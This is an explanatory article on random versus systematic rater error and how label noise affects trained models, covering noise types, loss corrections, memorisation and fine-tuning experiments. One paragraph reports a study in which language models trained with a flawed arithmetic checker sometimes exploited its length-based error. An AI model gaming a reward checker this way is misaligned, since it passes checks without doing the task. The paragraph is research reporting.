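# Random and systematic rater error, and what trained models learn from each

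## What makes a rater's error random or systematic?

Rater error is the difference between the judgement an AI model receives in training and the judgement it should have received. Most AI models learn from judgements, such as a doctor marking a scan as diseased, a customer picking the better of two replies, or a program marking a sum as correct. When judgements are wrong, the harm depends at least as much on whether the errors follow a pattern as on how many there are, because learning algorithms are built to find patterns. Here, a rater is any person, weaker model or automatic checker that supplies a judgement, and an item is the thing being judged.

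Judgements reach a model in several forms, the simplest of which is a label. Developers collect labelled items, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step so that the model becomes more likely to output each item's label. Chatbots learn from example answers in much the same way, with the question as the item and the written answer as the label. Comparing is less work for the rater, who only has to say which of two answers is better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer. A reward is a score for something the model itself has produced. In reinforcement learning, a reward model or a checker scores the model's outputs, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, lists example answers,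 human preferences and checkable rewards as the three main ways of turning a raw language model into a useful one. With rewards, unlike labels, the items are the model's own outputs, so training can change how often the rater sees the kind of item it gets wrong.

An item's true label is the correct judgement of it, and its given label is the one the rater supplied. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) write X for the item's features, Y for its true label and Ỹ for its given label. The learner has only X and Ỹ, and the aim is to predict Y. A rater's error is random if nobody could predict it from the item once the true label is known. It is systematic if features of the item do predict it, so that a model can learn it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, apply the same distinction to rewards. They count a checker's error as random if, given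 the correct reward, it is independent of the question and the model's output, and as systematic if it is a function of them.

Neither definition depends on how often the rater errs, or why. A careless rater who always skips the last page of long documents makes systematic errors, even though in ordinary use "random" suggests carelessness and "systematic" suggests bias. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives examples that fit the ordinary use, with inconsistent human judgements as random error and a language model's repeated misclassification of certain topics as systematic error.

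### Two raters who are each right 80% of the time

Suppose two raters sort medical scans into healthy and diseased, and each gets 80% of them right. The careless rater mislabels a random fifth of the scans. The consistent rater mislabels every scan from one clinic, which supplies a fifth of the scans, because the rater doesn't notice that the clinic's form prints the two tick-boxes in reverse order. The clinic's stamp appears in the corner of each of its scans.

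A developer trains a separate model on each rater's labels. In the ideal case, there are plenty of scans, each scan contains enough information to determine the diagnosis, and the models learn general rules instead of memorising individual scans.

Among scans of any recognisable kind, four out of five of the careless rater's labels are right. A model that learns the commonest label for each kind is therefore right every time. The developer, however, can only test it on held-out labels, meaning labels from the same rater that played no part in training. A fifth of those are wrong, so a perfect model agrees with only 80% of them. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, who set out the classic mathematical model of random label noise, made the same observation in general form: the correct rule disagrees with the labels at exactly the rate at which the labels are wrong. (They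 also proved that such noise does no lasting harm if the learner has enough examples and fewer than half the labels are wrong.)

The consistent rater's labels are correct except on scans with the stamp, where the diagnosis is always reversed. The model learns this rule, so its predictions match all of the rater's held-out labels but are wrong for every patient from that clinic.

| | Careless rater | Consistent rater |
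|---|---|---|
| Rater's own accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Model's agreement with held-out labels | 80% | 100% |
| Model's true accuracy | 100% | 80% |

A developer who had only the given labels would choose the wrong model.

Real cases are less clean, but a simulation found distortion in the same direction. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 artificial items with known true labels and corrupted the labels in different ways. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. The network scored higher against the true labels when the mistakes were random, but when the simulated rater overused one label, it could score higher against the corrupted labels and so appear more accurate than it was.

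*The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes a similar result. When the training and validation data contained the same labelling errors, models appeared to perform well even with 25% of the labels wrong. The problem also affects one common way of finding bad labels, which is to flag items where a trained model and the rater disagree. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) points out that if both make the same mistake on a type of item, they will agree and the error won't be flagged.

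### Three kinds of label noise

Researchers classify label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. In the simplest kind, called symmetric or uniform noise, every item has the same chance of being mislabeled, and every wrong label is equally likely. With an error rate of 20% and five possible labels, each item keeps its true label with probability 80% and receives each of the four wrong ones with probability 5%. A careless rater produces this kind of noise.

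Under class-dependent noise, the error rate depends only on the item's true label. A rater might miss a random 30% of diseased scans and never mistake a healthy scan for a diseased one. Item-dependent noise (usually called instance-dependent in the literature) is the general case, where the rate or direction of error can vary with anything about the item. It includes the errors of the consistent rater and of anyone who errs mostly on borderline cases.

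The names of the three kinds of noise can be misleading. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, adapt terms from the study of missing data and call them "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random". "At random" means class-dependent, and class-dependent noise is not always harmless. If the rater who misses 30% of diseased scans labels scans that clearly show the disease, 70% of the labels are still "diseased", and a model learns the right answer. But if the disease is present in only 60% of a blurry type of scan, just 42% of those scans (70% of 60%) are labeled "diseased". The model learns to answer "healthy", even though "diseased" is the better guess. With symmetric noise at 20%, 56% of the labels would have been "diseased", still a majority.

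So an error that is random by the definition above can still push a model in one direction if the item's features leave the true label in doubt. This probably happened in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, since a rater can overuse a label without regard to the item. Their results fit this explanation. They measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When the features predicted the true label very strongly, the network's measured performance became misleadingly high only once kappa fell below about 0.55. When the features were weak predictors, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8, a level that many in the field took as a guarantee of good data.

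Researchers have often studied the simpler kinds of error because they are easy to produce by flipping some labels in a clean dataset. Human mistakes are harder to imitate. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that human label errors correlate with the text being judged, so models may learn them too.

### Averaging over raters and averaging over items

All three kinds also omit who the rater is. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) notes that class-dependent and item-dependent models assume that a single process generates the noise for a whole dataset. In practice, several people usually share the work, so errors can cancel in a second way, which is easy to confuse with the one in the scan example.

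One kind of averaging is to have several raters judge the same item and take the majority label. If five careless raters are each 80% accurate and make mistakes independently, the majority label is right about 94% of the time. But if they all use the clinic's reversed form, it is right only 80% of the time, and adding more raters who use that form doesn't help. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) compares this to measuring people's height by standing them on bathroom scales. Repeating the measurement makes the result more reliable, but it still measures weight instead of height.

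A model can also pool labels across items during training, even if each item has only one label. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) simulated this with two noisy raters who each labelled a different half of 1,000 training items. On a separate test set that both raters labelled, they agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.58 (F1 runs from 0 to 1), while the model agreed with them at 0.67 because it had pooled what the labels on similar items had in common. These scores measure agreement, not whether the labels were correct, but they show that a model can agree with noisy raters more than the raters agree with each other.

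Which errors survive depends on the kind of averaging. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split a rater's error into three parts:

error = item part + rater part + occasion part

The occasion part is the slip of a tired or distracted person, who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false the next. Either kind of averaging removes it. The rater part is an error that the same person repeats. Someone without medical knowledge, for example, may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up. Colleagues who know better can outvote that person, but a model trained only on that person's labels can learn to reject similar claims. The item part comes from the item itself, such as an ambiguous sentence about "a bird in a cage that can talk", which could mean that either the bird or the cage talks. Adding raters does not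 help if they all misread the sentence the same way.

A model might still get an item right when every rater gets it wrong. Suppose every doctor mistakes an odd smudge on one scan for disease, and no other scan has a similar smudge. A model that has learned from thousands of other scans is unlikely to reproduce the mistake unless it memorises that scan. But if the same smudge appears on every scan from one machine, averaging across raters and across scans won't remove the error. Errors that many raters share and that follow a feature the model can detect are the hardest to remove.

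Chew and colleagues estimated the three parts on 500 pairs of sentences, where four people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Differences between items were largest, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the statistical model's scale, compared with 0.30 for differences between raters and 0.22 for differences between occasions. That suggests extra raters would not remove a good deal of the error. But they took the consensus label as the true one, so an item that all four people misread in the same way would count as having no error.

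### What the learner can detect

Whether a rater's errors are systematic depends on the particular learner's inputs and abilities as well as on the rater. If we crop the clinic's stamp out of every scan in the consistent rater example, and the clinic's scans otherwise look like the others, nothing in the image predicts the error anymore. The rater and the labels are the same, but the mistakes are now random for this learner, and in the ideal case the model becomes fully correct. A stronger model, or one with more information about each item, may learn a pattern that a weaker one would have averaged away.

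Richie and colleagues tested something close to this. In some of their simulations the raters' judgements depended partly on a variable that the model never received. The raters were using it consistently, but to the model its effects were indistinguishable from noise, and when the variable mattered enough the model agreed with the raters less than they agreed with each other. (Here the hidden variable was part of the judgement itself, so missing it was a loss. With the clinic's stamp it is a gain.)

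A further condition applies in reinforcement learning, where the model must be able to produce the pattern as well as detect it. Egashira and colleagues trained language models on arithmetic with a systematic error in the checker, which wrongly accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. The models mostly did not learn to hit the range, and the rate of wrongly accepted answers usually stayed below 30%. In most settings the error slowed training, much as random noise does. The models exploited the error more when the range lay around 300, close to the length their answers tended towards anyway.

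Difficulty is the most awkward case. Raters make more mistakes on hard items, so the *rate* of error is predictable, and it is tempting to call all such errors systematic. Whether a model learns them depends on which way they go. Richie and colleagues' basic rater shows the harmless version. Each item has a score x, and the rater calls it positive with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). Say that items above zero are truly positive. The rater is right 88% of the time at x = 2, 62% of the time at x = 0.5, and is tossing a coin at zero. Errors pile up on the borderline items, but the right label is the commoner one everywhere else, and a model can find the correct cut-off. Now replace x with x + 0.5 in the formula, so that the rater leans slightly towards "positive". Items between −0.5 and zero get the wrong label more often than the right one, and the model learns a cut-off that is off by half a point.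 Both raters make most of their mistakes on hard items, and the rate of error alone would not tell them apart. (For errors of the leaning kind, Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on what any method can recover from the given labels alone.)

In the sentence-pair data, errors depended strongly on difficulty. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, while surface features such as sentence length and shared words predicted almost none of the errors. Part of the ninefold difference comes from the method, because Chew and colleagues used the raters' own labels to identify the ambiguous items. Some of those items may also have no single true label, so some of the counted errors may be reasonable disagreement.

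Researchers disagree about whether ambiguity causes random or systematic error. The *Methodological Guide* lists ambiguous text as a source of random error. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) calls errors from ambiguity systematic because they come from the task and are largely unavoidable. It calls errors that come from the annotator random, including those caused by a lack of expertise. By the definitions used here, neither rule works for every case. An ambiguous item produces random error if it splits raters evenly, but systematic error if most of them misread it in the same recognisable way. A lack of expertise that always affects the same topic also produces systematic error, at least for any model that can recognise the topic.

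## Why can a model be more accurate than the randomly wrong labels it learned from?

The model that learned from the careless rater was more accurate than the rater because the right label was still the most common one for each kind of scan. With two classes, this holds as long as the rater mislabels fewer than half of the scans of each kind.

Call the two labels positive and negative, and let η(x) be the true chance that an item with features x is positive. If a scan settles the diagnosis, η(x) is 0 or 1. If six in ten scans of a blurry type show disease, it is 0.6. Now suppose the rater flips every label with the same probability ρ, whatever the item. A given label can be positive because the item is positive and the rater got it right, or because the item is negative and the rater flipped it:

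chance of a positive given label = (1 − ρ)η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)) = (1 − 2ρ)η(x) + ρ

Subtracting one half from this gives (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − ½). When ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so the given label is more likely to be positive than negative exactly when the true label is. When ρ is one half, the factor is zero and the labels contain no information about the true labels. When ρ is above one half, the factor is negative and the model learns to predict the opposite of the true label.

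Angluin and Laird proved their result by comparing whole rules. A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of items disagrees with the given labels at a rate of ρ + d(1 − 2ρ). This rate is lowest for the correct rule, where d = 0, and rises with every mistake. The learner should therefore pick the rule that disagrees with the labels least. A learner that demanded a rule fitting every label, as it could with perfect data, could reject the correct rule because of a single wrong label. With symmetric noise, the learner can ignore the noise and still end up with the right rule, a property Zhu and colleagues call "immunity".

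With more than two classes the limit is looser, because the errors are split among several wrong labels. With ten classes, for example, the right label stays the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong, provided that each item's features determine its class and errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels.

### The price in data

Suppose a certain kind of scan always shows disease and the rater flips 45% of labels at random. On average, 55% of those scans are labeled "diseased", but in a small sample "healthy" could easily be the more common label. The right label's average lead is 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the fraction of labels flipped, while chance fluctuations in a sample of n labels shrink only as 1/√n. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so halving the lead quadruples it.

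| Flip rate ρ | Data needed relative to clean labels, 1/(1 − 2ρ)² | Labels needed for a 95% chance that the majority is right, for one kind of item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 3 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 times | 15 |
| 0.45 | 100 times | about 270 |

Zhu and colleagues' bound on a learner's extra error has the same form. It is proportional to √(V/n)/κ, where V measures how flexible the learner's family of rules is and κ is the strength of the remaining signal, which here equals 1 − 2ρ. To keep the bound fixed as κ falls, n must grow as 1/κ².

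Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, calculated how much information one noisy label can carry about the correct rule. As ρ approaches one half, that amount shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2ρ)², so every algorithm, however clever, needs correspondingly more labels.

### Probabilities shrink, but the ranking survives

Many models output a probability as well as a label, and random errors distort that probability even with unlimited data. At ρ = 0.3, a patient with a true risk of 95% gets a predicted risk of 68%, a patient with a true risk of 5% gets 32%, and no prediction goes above 70% or below 30%.

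A higher true risk always produces a higher prediction, so a hospital that uses the model to decide whom to see first would still see patients in the right order. But no prediction would be above 80%, so a hospital that used that threshold to call patients in would call in nobody. If the hospital knows ρ, it can recover the true risk by subtracting ρ from the prediction and dividing by 1 − 2ρ.

### When one class attracts more errors

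Raters often miss positives more than they invent them, or the reverse. Let ρ₊ be the chance that the rater marks a positive item negative, and ρ₋ the chance that the rater marks a negative item positive. The chance of a positive given label becomes (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η(x) + ρ₋. If the two rates add up to less than one, this exceeds one half when

η(x) > (½ − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

For the rater who misses 30% of diseased scans and raises no false alarms, the model's threshold for calling a scan diseased is a true disease probability of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. This is why the model got the blurry scans wrong, which had a probability of 0.6. The rater's errors don't change the ranking of items, so anyone who knows the miss and false-alarm rates can move the threshold back to 0.5.

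Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out two ways to do this during training. One is to correct the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise. Write ℓ(t, y) for the penalty when the model outputs t and the label is y. They looked for a replacement penalty ℓ̃ that, averaged over the rater's random flips, equals the penalty the true label would have produced:

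(1 − ρ₊)ℓ̃(t, +) + ρ₊ℓ̃(t, −) = ℓ(t, +)

(1 − ρ₋)ℓ̃(t, −) + ρ₋ℓ̃(t, +) = ℓ(t, −)

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

ℓ̃(t, +) = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ(t, +) − ρ₊ℓ(t, −)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

ℓ̃(t, −) = [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ(t, −) − ρ₋ℓ(t, +)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

If 60 out of 100 blurry scans are diseased, the rater marks on average 42 scans "diseased" and 58 "healthy". The ordinary penalty is 1 for each disagreement with a label. With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0, the penalties stay the same for scans marked "healthy". For a scan marked "diseased", the penalty for answering "healthy" rises to 1/0.7, about 1.43, and the penalty for answering "diseased" falls from 0 to −0.3/0.7, about −0.43.

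| Model's answer for all 100 scans | Penalty from given labels | Corrected penalty | Penalty from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diseased" | 58 | 58 − 18 = 40 | 40 |
| "Healthy" | 42 | 60 | 60 |

On average, the uncorrected penalty favours "healthy", while the corrected one favours "diseased" by the same margin as the true labels would. But dividing by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ magnifies chance fluctuations in any particular sample, so the correction doesn't remove the need for more data.

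The second method keeps the same penalties but weights them by label. Disagreeing with a "diseased" label gets a weight of 0.65, and disagreeing with a "healthy" label gets 0.35. The total penalty is then 27.3 for answering "healthy" and 20.3 for answering "diseased". This is the same as having the model answer "diseased" whenever at least 35% of the labels for that kind of scan are "diseased".

Natarajan and colleagues tested the methods on data whose labels they had flipped themselves. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset, accuracy was 90.8% with clean labels and 88.5% with 40% of each class flipped. Results were worse on small real datasets. On a heart dataset with 270 cases, the corrected loss reached 83% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped but only 57% with 40% flipped. Always guessing the larger class would have scored 56%. Much of the drop is probably due to the amount of data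 needed to match training on clean labels, which rises from about 2.8 times as much at 20% to 25 times as much at 40%.

Developers rarely know the error rates. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the assumed rates on held-out noisy labels and found that moderately wrong values usually did little harm. For symmetric noise, Angluin and Laird showed that the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels estimates ρ. But this works only if the errors are random. A model can match the consistent rater's labels perfectly, so the estimate for that rater would be zero.

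### Neural networks with mostly random labels

The algebra assumes that the learner finds the best rule, but a neural network isn't guaranteed to. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested image classifiers with far worse labels than most raters would supply. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled ones for each. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they raised α to 100. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 from pure guessing. A four-layer convolutional network, a design suited to images, still recognised 91% of the digits in a clean test set. A perceptron, the simplest kind of network, recognised about 40%.

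Networks tolerated fewer random labels on harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, a 101-layer network trained with ten random labels per clean one classified 85% of test images correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, an 18-layer network trained with five random labels per clean one had the correct label among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

Most of the random labels were attached to repeated copies of the same images, so a network might have found the correct label for each image by pooling that image's labels. Rolnick and colleagues checked this on MNIST by attaching the random labels to other images instead. The results were essentially the same, which suggests that the network was pooling labels across similar images.

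They also tested uneven errors, with 20 noisy labels per clean one and some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one, which matches the condition given by the algebra. In all these experiments, the wrong label could depend on the true class but not on the image.

The network also needed more data when more of the labels were random. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. Counting the random labels too, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000 items, or about 23-fold. The right label's lead over each wrong one is 1/(1 + α), so under the squared rule, the training set should grow by a factor of (51/11)², or about 21.

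Rolnick and colleagues attribute this to the way training averages its adjustments over a batch of items. Random labels push the network in different directions and roughly cancel, while correct labels push it the same way. Larger batches made their networks more robust, and when they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall at all as α, the number of noisy labels per clean label, rose. For a given amount of data, clean labels were still always better than noisy ones. Random errors in rewards also weaken the signal in reinforcement learning. The experiments later became part of a dispute over whether models trained on flawed human judgements would learn the truth or the judgements.

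### Memorising the wrong labels

Averaging across items works only while the model treats similar items alike. A large enough network can also memorize items individually, and if each item has a single label, the network then reproduces the rater's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that neural networks can fit even random data.

Networks usually learn the general pattern before they memorise the wrong labels. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) credits Arpit and colleagues (2017) with finding that networks trained on partly wrong labels do best on clean test data early in training, then get worse as they fit the training labels more closely. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured the two phases in simple layered networks called multilayer perceptrons. After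 five passes through the data, the network gave the true label for 96% of the mislabelled training items when 20% of the labels were corrupted, and for 83% when 80% were corrupted. Accuracy on clean test items peaked between the third and sixth passes, and memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth. After 200 passes, the network reproduced at least 96% of the wrong labels.

This order may arise because correct labels on similar items reinforce each other, while random mistakes cancel out, as Rolnick and colleagues describe. Fitting wrong labels also requires a network's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) to move far from their starting values, according to a 2020 result by Li and colleagues cited in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

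A developer can therefore stop training before memorisation sets in. If the noise is symmetric, they can use held-out noisy labels to decide when to stop. The model's disagreement with those labels is ρ + d(1 − 2ρ), which is lowest when its true error d is lowest. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* reports that even when training continues too long, a network's inner layers can retain information that would support better answers than the network gives.

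Arithmetic tasks complicate this advice. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on reasoning tasks that included wrong sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models learned the general rule first and memorised the wrong answers later, but they remained almost perfect on new problems. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also on arithmetic, models instead memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones and quickly reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy improved substantially only later, so stopping at the first sign of memorisation would have produced a worse model.

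### Fine-tuning language models on flipped labels

Developers now usually take a language model already trained on a great deal of text and fine-tune it on a smaller labelled set. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned three fairly small models to classify reviews as positive or negative, with some of the training labels flipped. The table gives accuracy on a clean test set.

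| Correct training labels | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 80% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 70% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

In eight of the nine noisy settings, the model was more accurate than its labels. The exception was Qwen2 trained on labels that were 60% correct. It had scored 70% before fine-tuning, so the noisy labels made it worse. With unlimited data and no memorisation, symmetric noise would not have reduced accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether limited data or memorisation caused the losses. The figures are somewhat erratic, since Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with 20%.

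The same study included tasks with written answers, where a wrong label was an answer or translation taken at random from elsewhere in the data. Replacing 40% of the reference translations lowered Llama-2's BLEU score (a 0–100 measure of overlap with a reference translation) only from 52.0 to 50.4. This would be expected if random wrong answers are spread over so many possibilities that none comes up nearly as often as the right one. But that doesn't explain the question-answering results, where Llama-2's F1 (here on a 0–100 scale) fell from 85.7 to 52.2 with 30% of the answers replaced, but only to 73.9 with 40% replaced.

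Training only a small number of a model's parameters might prevent it from memorising wrong labels, but the evidence is mixed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which methods that do this were generally more robust to wrong labels than full fine-tuning. The paper's own check on GPT-2 found no such benefit. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 73.9% with LoRA, one of these methods, and 75.5% with full fine-tuning.

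When a model learns from worked solutions, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer in which many isolated slips, such as miscalculations, did little harm to language models, but even a few logical errors that corrupted every later step affected them noticeably.

### Why the average error rate is not enough

Developers can collect more labels and watch for memorisation, but they have less control over whether errors are independent of the item. Without independence, an average error rate below one half doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the correct rule. Angluin and Laird show this with two items, a and b, both truly positive. Item a makes up 10% of the examples, and the rater mislabels it 60% of the time. Item b makes up the other 90% and is mislabelled 48% of the time. The average error rate is 49.2%,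 so the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The wrong rule, which calls only b positive, disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will choose the wrong one, and more data will make that choice more certain.

Errors chosen by an adversary limit a model's accuracy much more than random errors do. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any accuracy short of perfection when labels are flipped at random with probability below one half, but that in several adversarial noise models the best error rate any algorithm can guarantee is roughly the noise rate. In those models, an adversary who corrupts 20% of the examples can hold the learner to about 80% accuracy, no better than the labels.

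## What does a model learn when errors depend on the item?

Random errors can leave a model more accurate than its rater, but errors concentrated on certain items can make it much less accurate. Suppose there are two labels, each item's features determine which is correct, and the rater is wrong 20% of the time. If all the errors fall on the same 39% of items, about 51% of the labels on those items are wrong, and an ideal learner gets all of those items wrong. Its accuracy is 61%, below the rater's 80%.

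### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues measure how well the given labels point to the true label of each item. As before, η(x) is the true chance that an item with features x is positive. Write η̃(x) for the chance that its given label is positive. With two classes, the item's relative signal strength is

(η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), or zero if this is negative

With symmetric noise, the signal strength is 1 − 2ρ for every item, where ρ is the flip rate. Of the blurry scans, 60% show disease but only 42% are labeled "diseased", so the ratio is −0.08/0.1 and the signal strength is zero. The signal strength can also exceed 1. If a rater calls all the blurry scans "diseased", the ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5, and the more likely diagnosis is easier to learn than it would be from true labels.

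With more than two classes, each label has a given gap, which is how far it trails the most common given label, and a true gap, which is how far it trails the most common true label. The signal strength is the smallest ratio of given gap to true gap, excluding labels for which both gaps are zero. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with three classes.

| Chances of the three true labels | Chances of the three given labels | Relative signal strength |
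|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.7, 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.67 |

In the top row, the correct label leads its nearest rival by 0.3 instead of 1. In the next row, the rater always gives the same wrong label, so there is no signal. The last two rows show why an ordinary measure of distance between probabilities, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, would be misleading. By that measure, the given labels in the bottom row are more than ten times closer to the true ones than those in the row above, but they are slightly less useful for finding the most likely label, which is all a classifier has to do.

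### What the labels can and cannot guarantee

Suppose the signal strength exceeds some level κ on all but a fraction ε of items. Let K be the number of classes and n the number of training labels, and call a model's extra error the amount by which its error rate exceeds that of the best possible rule. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for every learning method, there is a problem of this kind on which its average extra error is at least

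(1 − 1/K)ε + c/(κ√n)

where c is a constant. They also prove that the simplest method comes close to this limit. It picks the rule that disagrees with the given labels least and makes no allowance for noise, and its average extra error is at most

ε + C√(V/n)/κ

V again measures how flexible the family of rules is, and C includes logarithmic factors. The family must contain the rule that best predicts the given labels.

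More data shrinks only the terms containing n. The ε term stays, but it slightly overstates the error that remains, because it counts items with a weak signal as well as those with none, and enough data can reveal a weak signal. A refined version of the upper bound lets signal strength fade gradually towards zero. Its remaining error is the share of items on which the raters' most likely answer is wrong or tied with a wrong one. The rest of this bound shrinks more slowly, and in one typical case halving it takes about 16 times as much data instead of four.

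The proof of the lower bound builds its worst case from a kind of item that makes up a fraction ε of the data and always gets the same label from the rater. The item's true label could be any of the K classes, and the training data would be identical in every case, so any method is wrong about these items in most of those cases.

The rater with the reversed form, for example, labeled the clinic's scans, which make up 20% of the total. Those labels would be exactly the same if the rater were right and every one of those patients had the opposite diagnosis.

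| How the model treats the clinic's scans | Overall error if the form is reversed | Overall error if the labels are right |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the labels | 20% | 0% |
| Reverses the labels | 0% | 20% |
| Tosses a coin | 10% | 10% |

No method using only these labels can guarantee an error below 10% in both situations, and a coin toss achieves 10% only if someone knows which clinic to doubt. So ordinary training is close to optimal only in that no other method can guarantee a much lower error. It can still do badly on a particular problem, and a method that happens to guess right can do better.

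Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reached a similar conclusion with a less extreme rater. Suppose one type of item is positive two times in three and another is positive one time in three. If the rater misses a quarter of the first type's positives and marks a quarter of the second type's negatives as positive, both types get "positive" labels exactly half the time. A learner that sees only one of the types can't tell which it is, even if the data also include items whose true label is certain. Such items are enough to estimate the error rates when errors depend only on the class.

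Let r be the largest possible sum of an item's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Im and Grigas show that no method can guarantee an extra error below r/16, however much data it has, while ordinary training keeps the extra error below 3r plus a term that shrinks to zero as data grows. With enough data, both limits are proportional to r, but the upper limit is about 48 times the lower, so they are little help in predicting the actual error on a given dataset.

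### Assumptions that escape the limit

The limit applies to methods that use only the given labels. If a developer knows that the rater misses a random 30% of diseased scans, the corrections that Natarajan and colleagues worked out recover the right answer for the blurry scans, even though those scans have a signal strength of zero. A set of items with known true labels also helps, because it can reveal that the clinic's form is reversed.

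Other ways around the limit rely on assumptions about how errors vary. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that the best classifier doesn't change if, on each item, the rater is equally likely to flip a positive or a negative label. The flip rate can differ from item to item as long as it stays below one half, because the argument for symmetric noise applies to each item separately. *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (2021) allows any amount of noise on items near the boundary between classes, provided the noise falls toward zero on clearer ones. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) assumes that similar items have similar error rates. This helps estimate the rates, but it wouldn't by itself expose the reversed form, because all the clinic's scans have the same error rate.

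Raters can also supply more information than a single label per item. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) uses a confidence score attached to each label. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an item's error rates, if each label is informative about the truth. The proof uses Kruskal's theorem, which requires the labels to be independent once the true label is known, so it does not apply when raters share a mistake.

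These conditions may well hold in many datasets, but the given labels alone usually can't confirm them, because the same labels would also be consistent with a condition failing.

### Experiments that vary where the errors fall

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) tested whether more data helps. The experiment used small pictures of clothing, kept 35% of the training labels wrong, and varied how the errors were distributed. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels.

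| Share of training data used | Uniform errors | Errors concentrated in certain regions | Errors on items near class boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 65% | 66% |
| 10% | 82% | 74% | 77% |
| 40% | 88% | 81% | 75% |
| 100% | 89% | 83% | 76% |

With uniform errors, accuracy kept rising until it levelled off near 89%. With errors near the boundaries, accuracy stopped improving after the first tenth of the data, as would happen if the network had learned a displaced boundary.

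Errors far from the boundary can do even more damage. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues trained a small network on points generated from up to ten overlapping classes. When errors were uniform, the network stayed accurate until the error rate was close to 90%, the threshold for ten classes. When errors were concentrated on the clearest items, accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. An error on a borderline item does little harm, since the best rule would often be wrong there too, but enough errors in the middle of a class create a boundary where there should be none.

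Oyen and colleagues also tested methods designed for noisy labels. CleanLab removes labels that look wrong, and Co-Teaching trains two networks that select examples for each other. Both helped on the ten-class data at 10% noise. At higher noise levels, CleanLab had little effect and Co-Teaching did worse than ordinary training.

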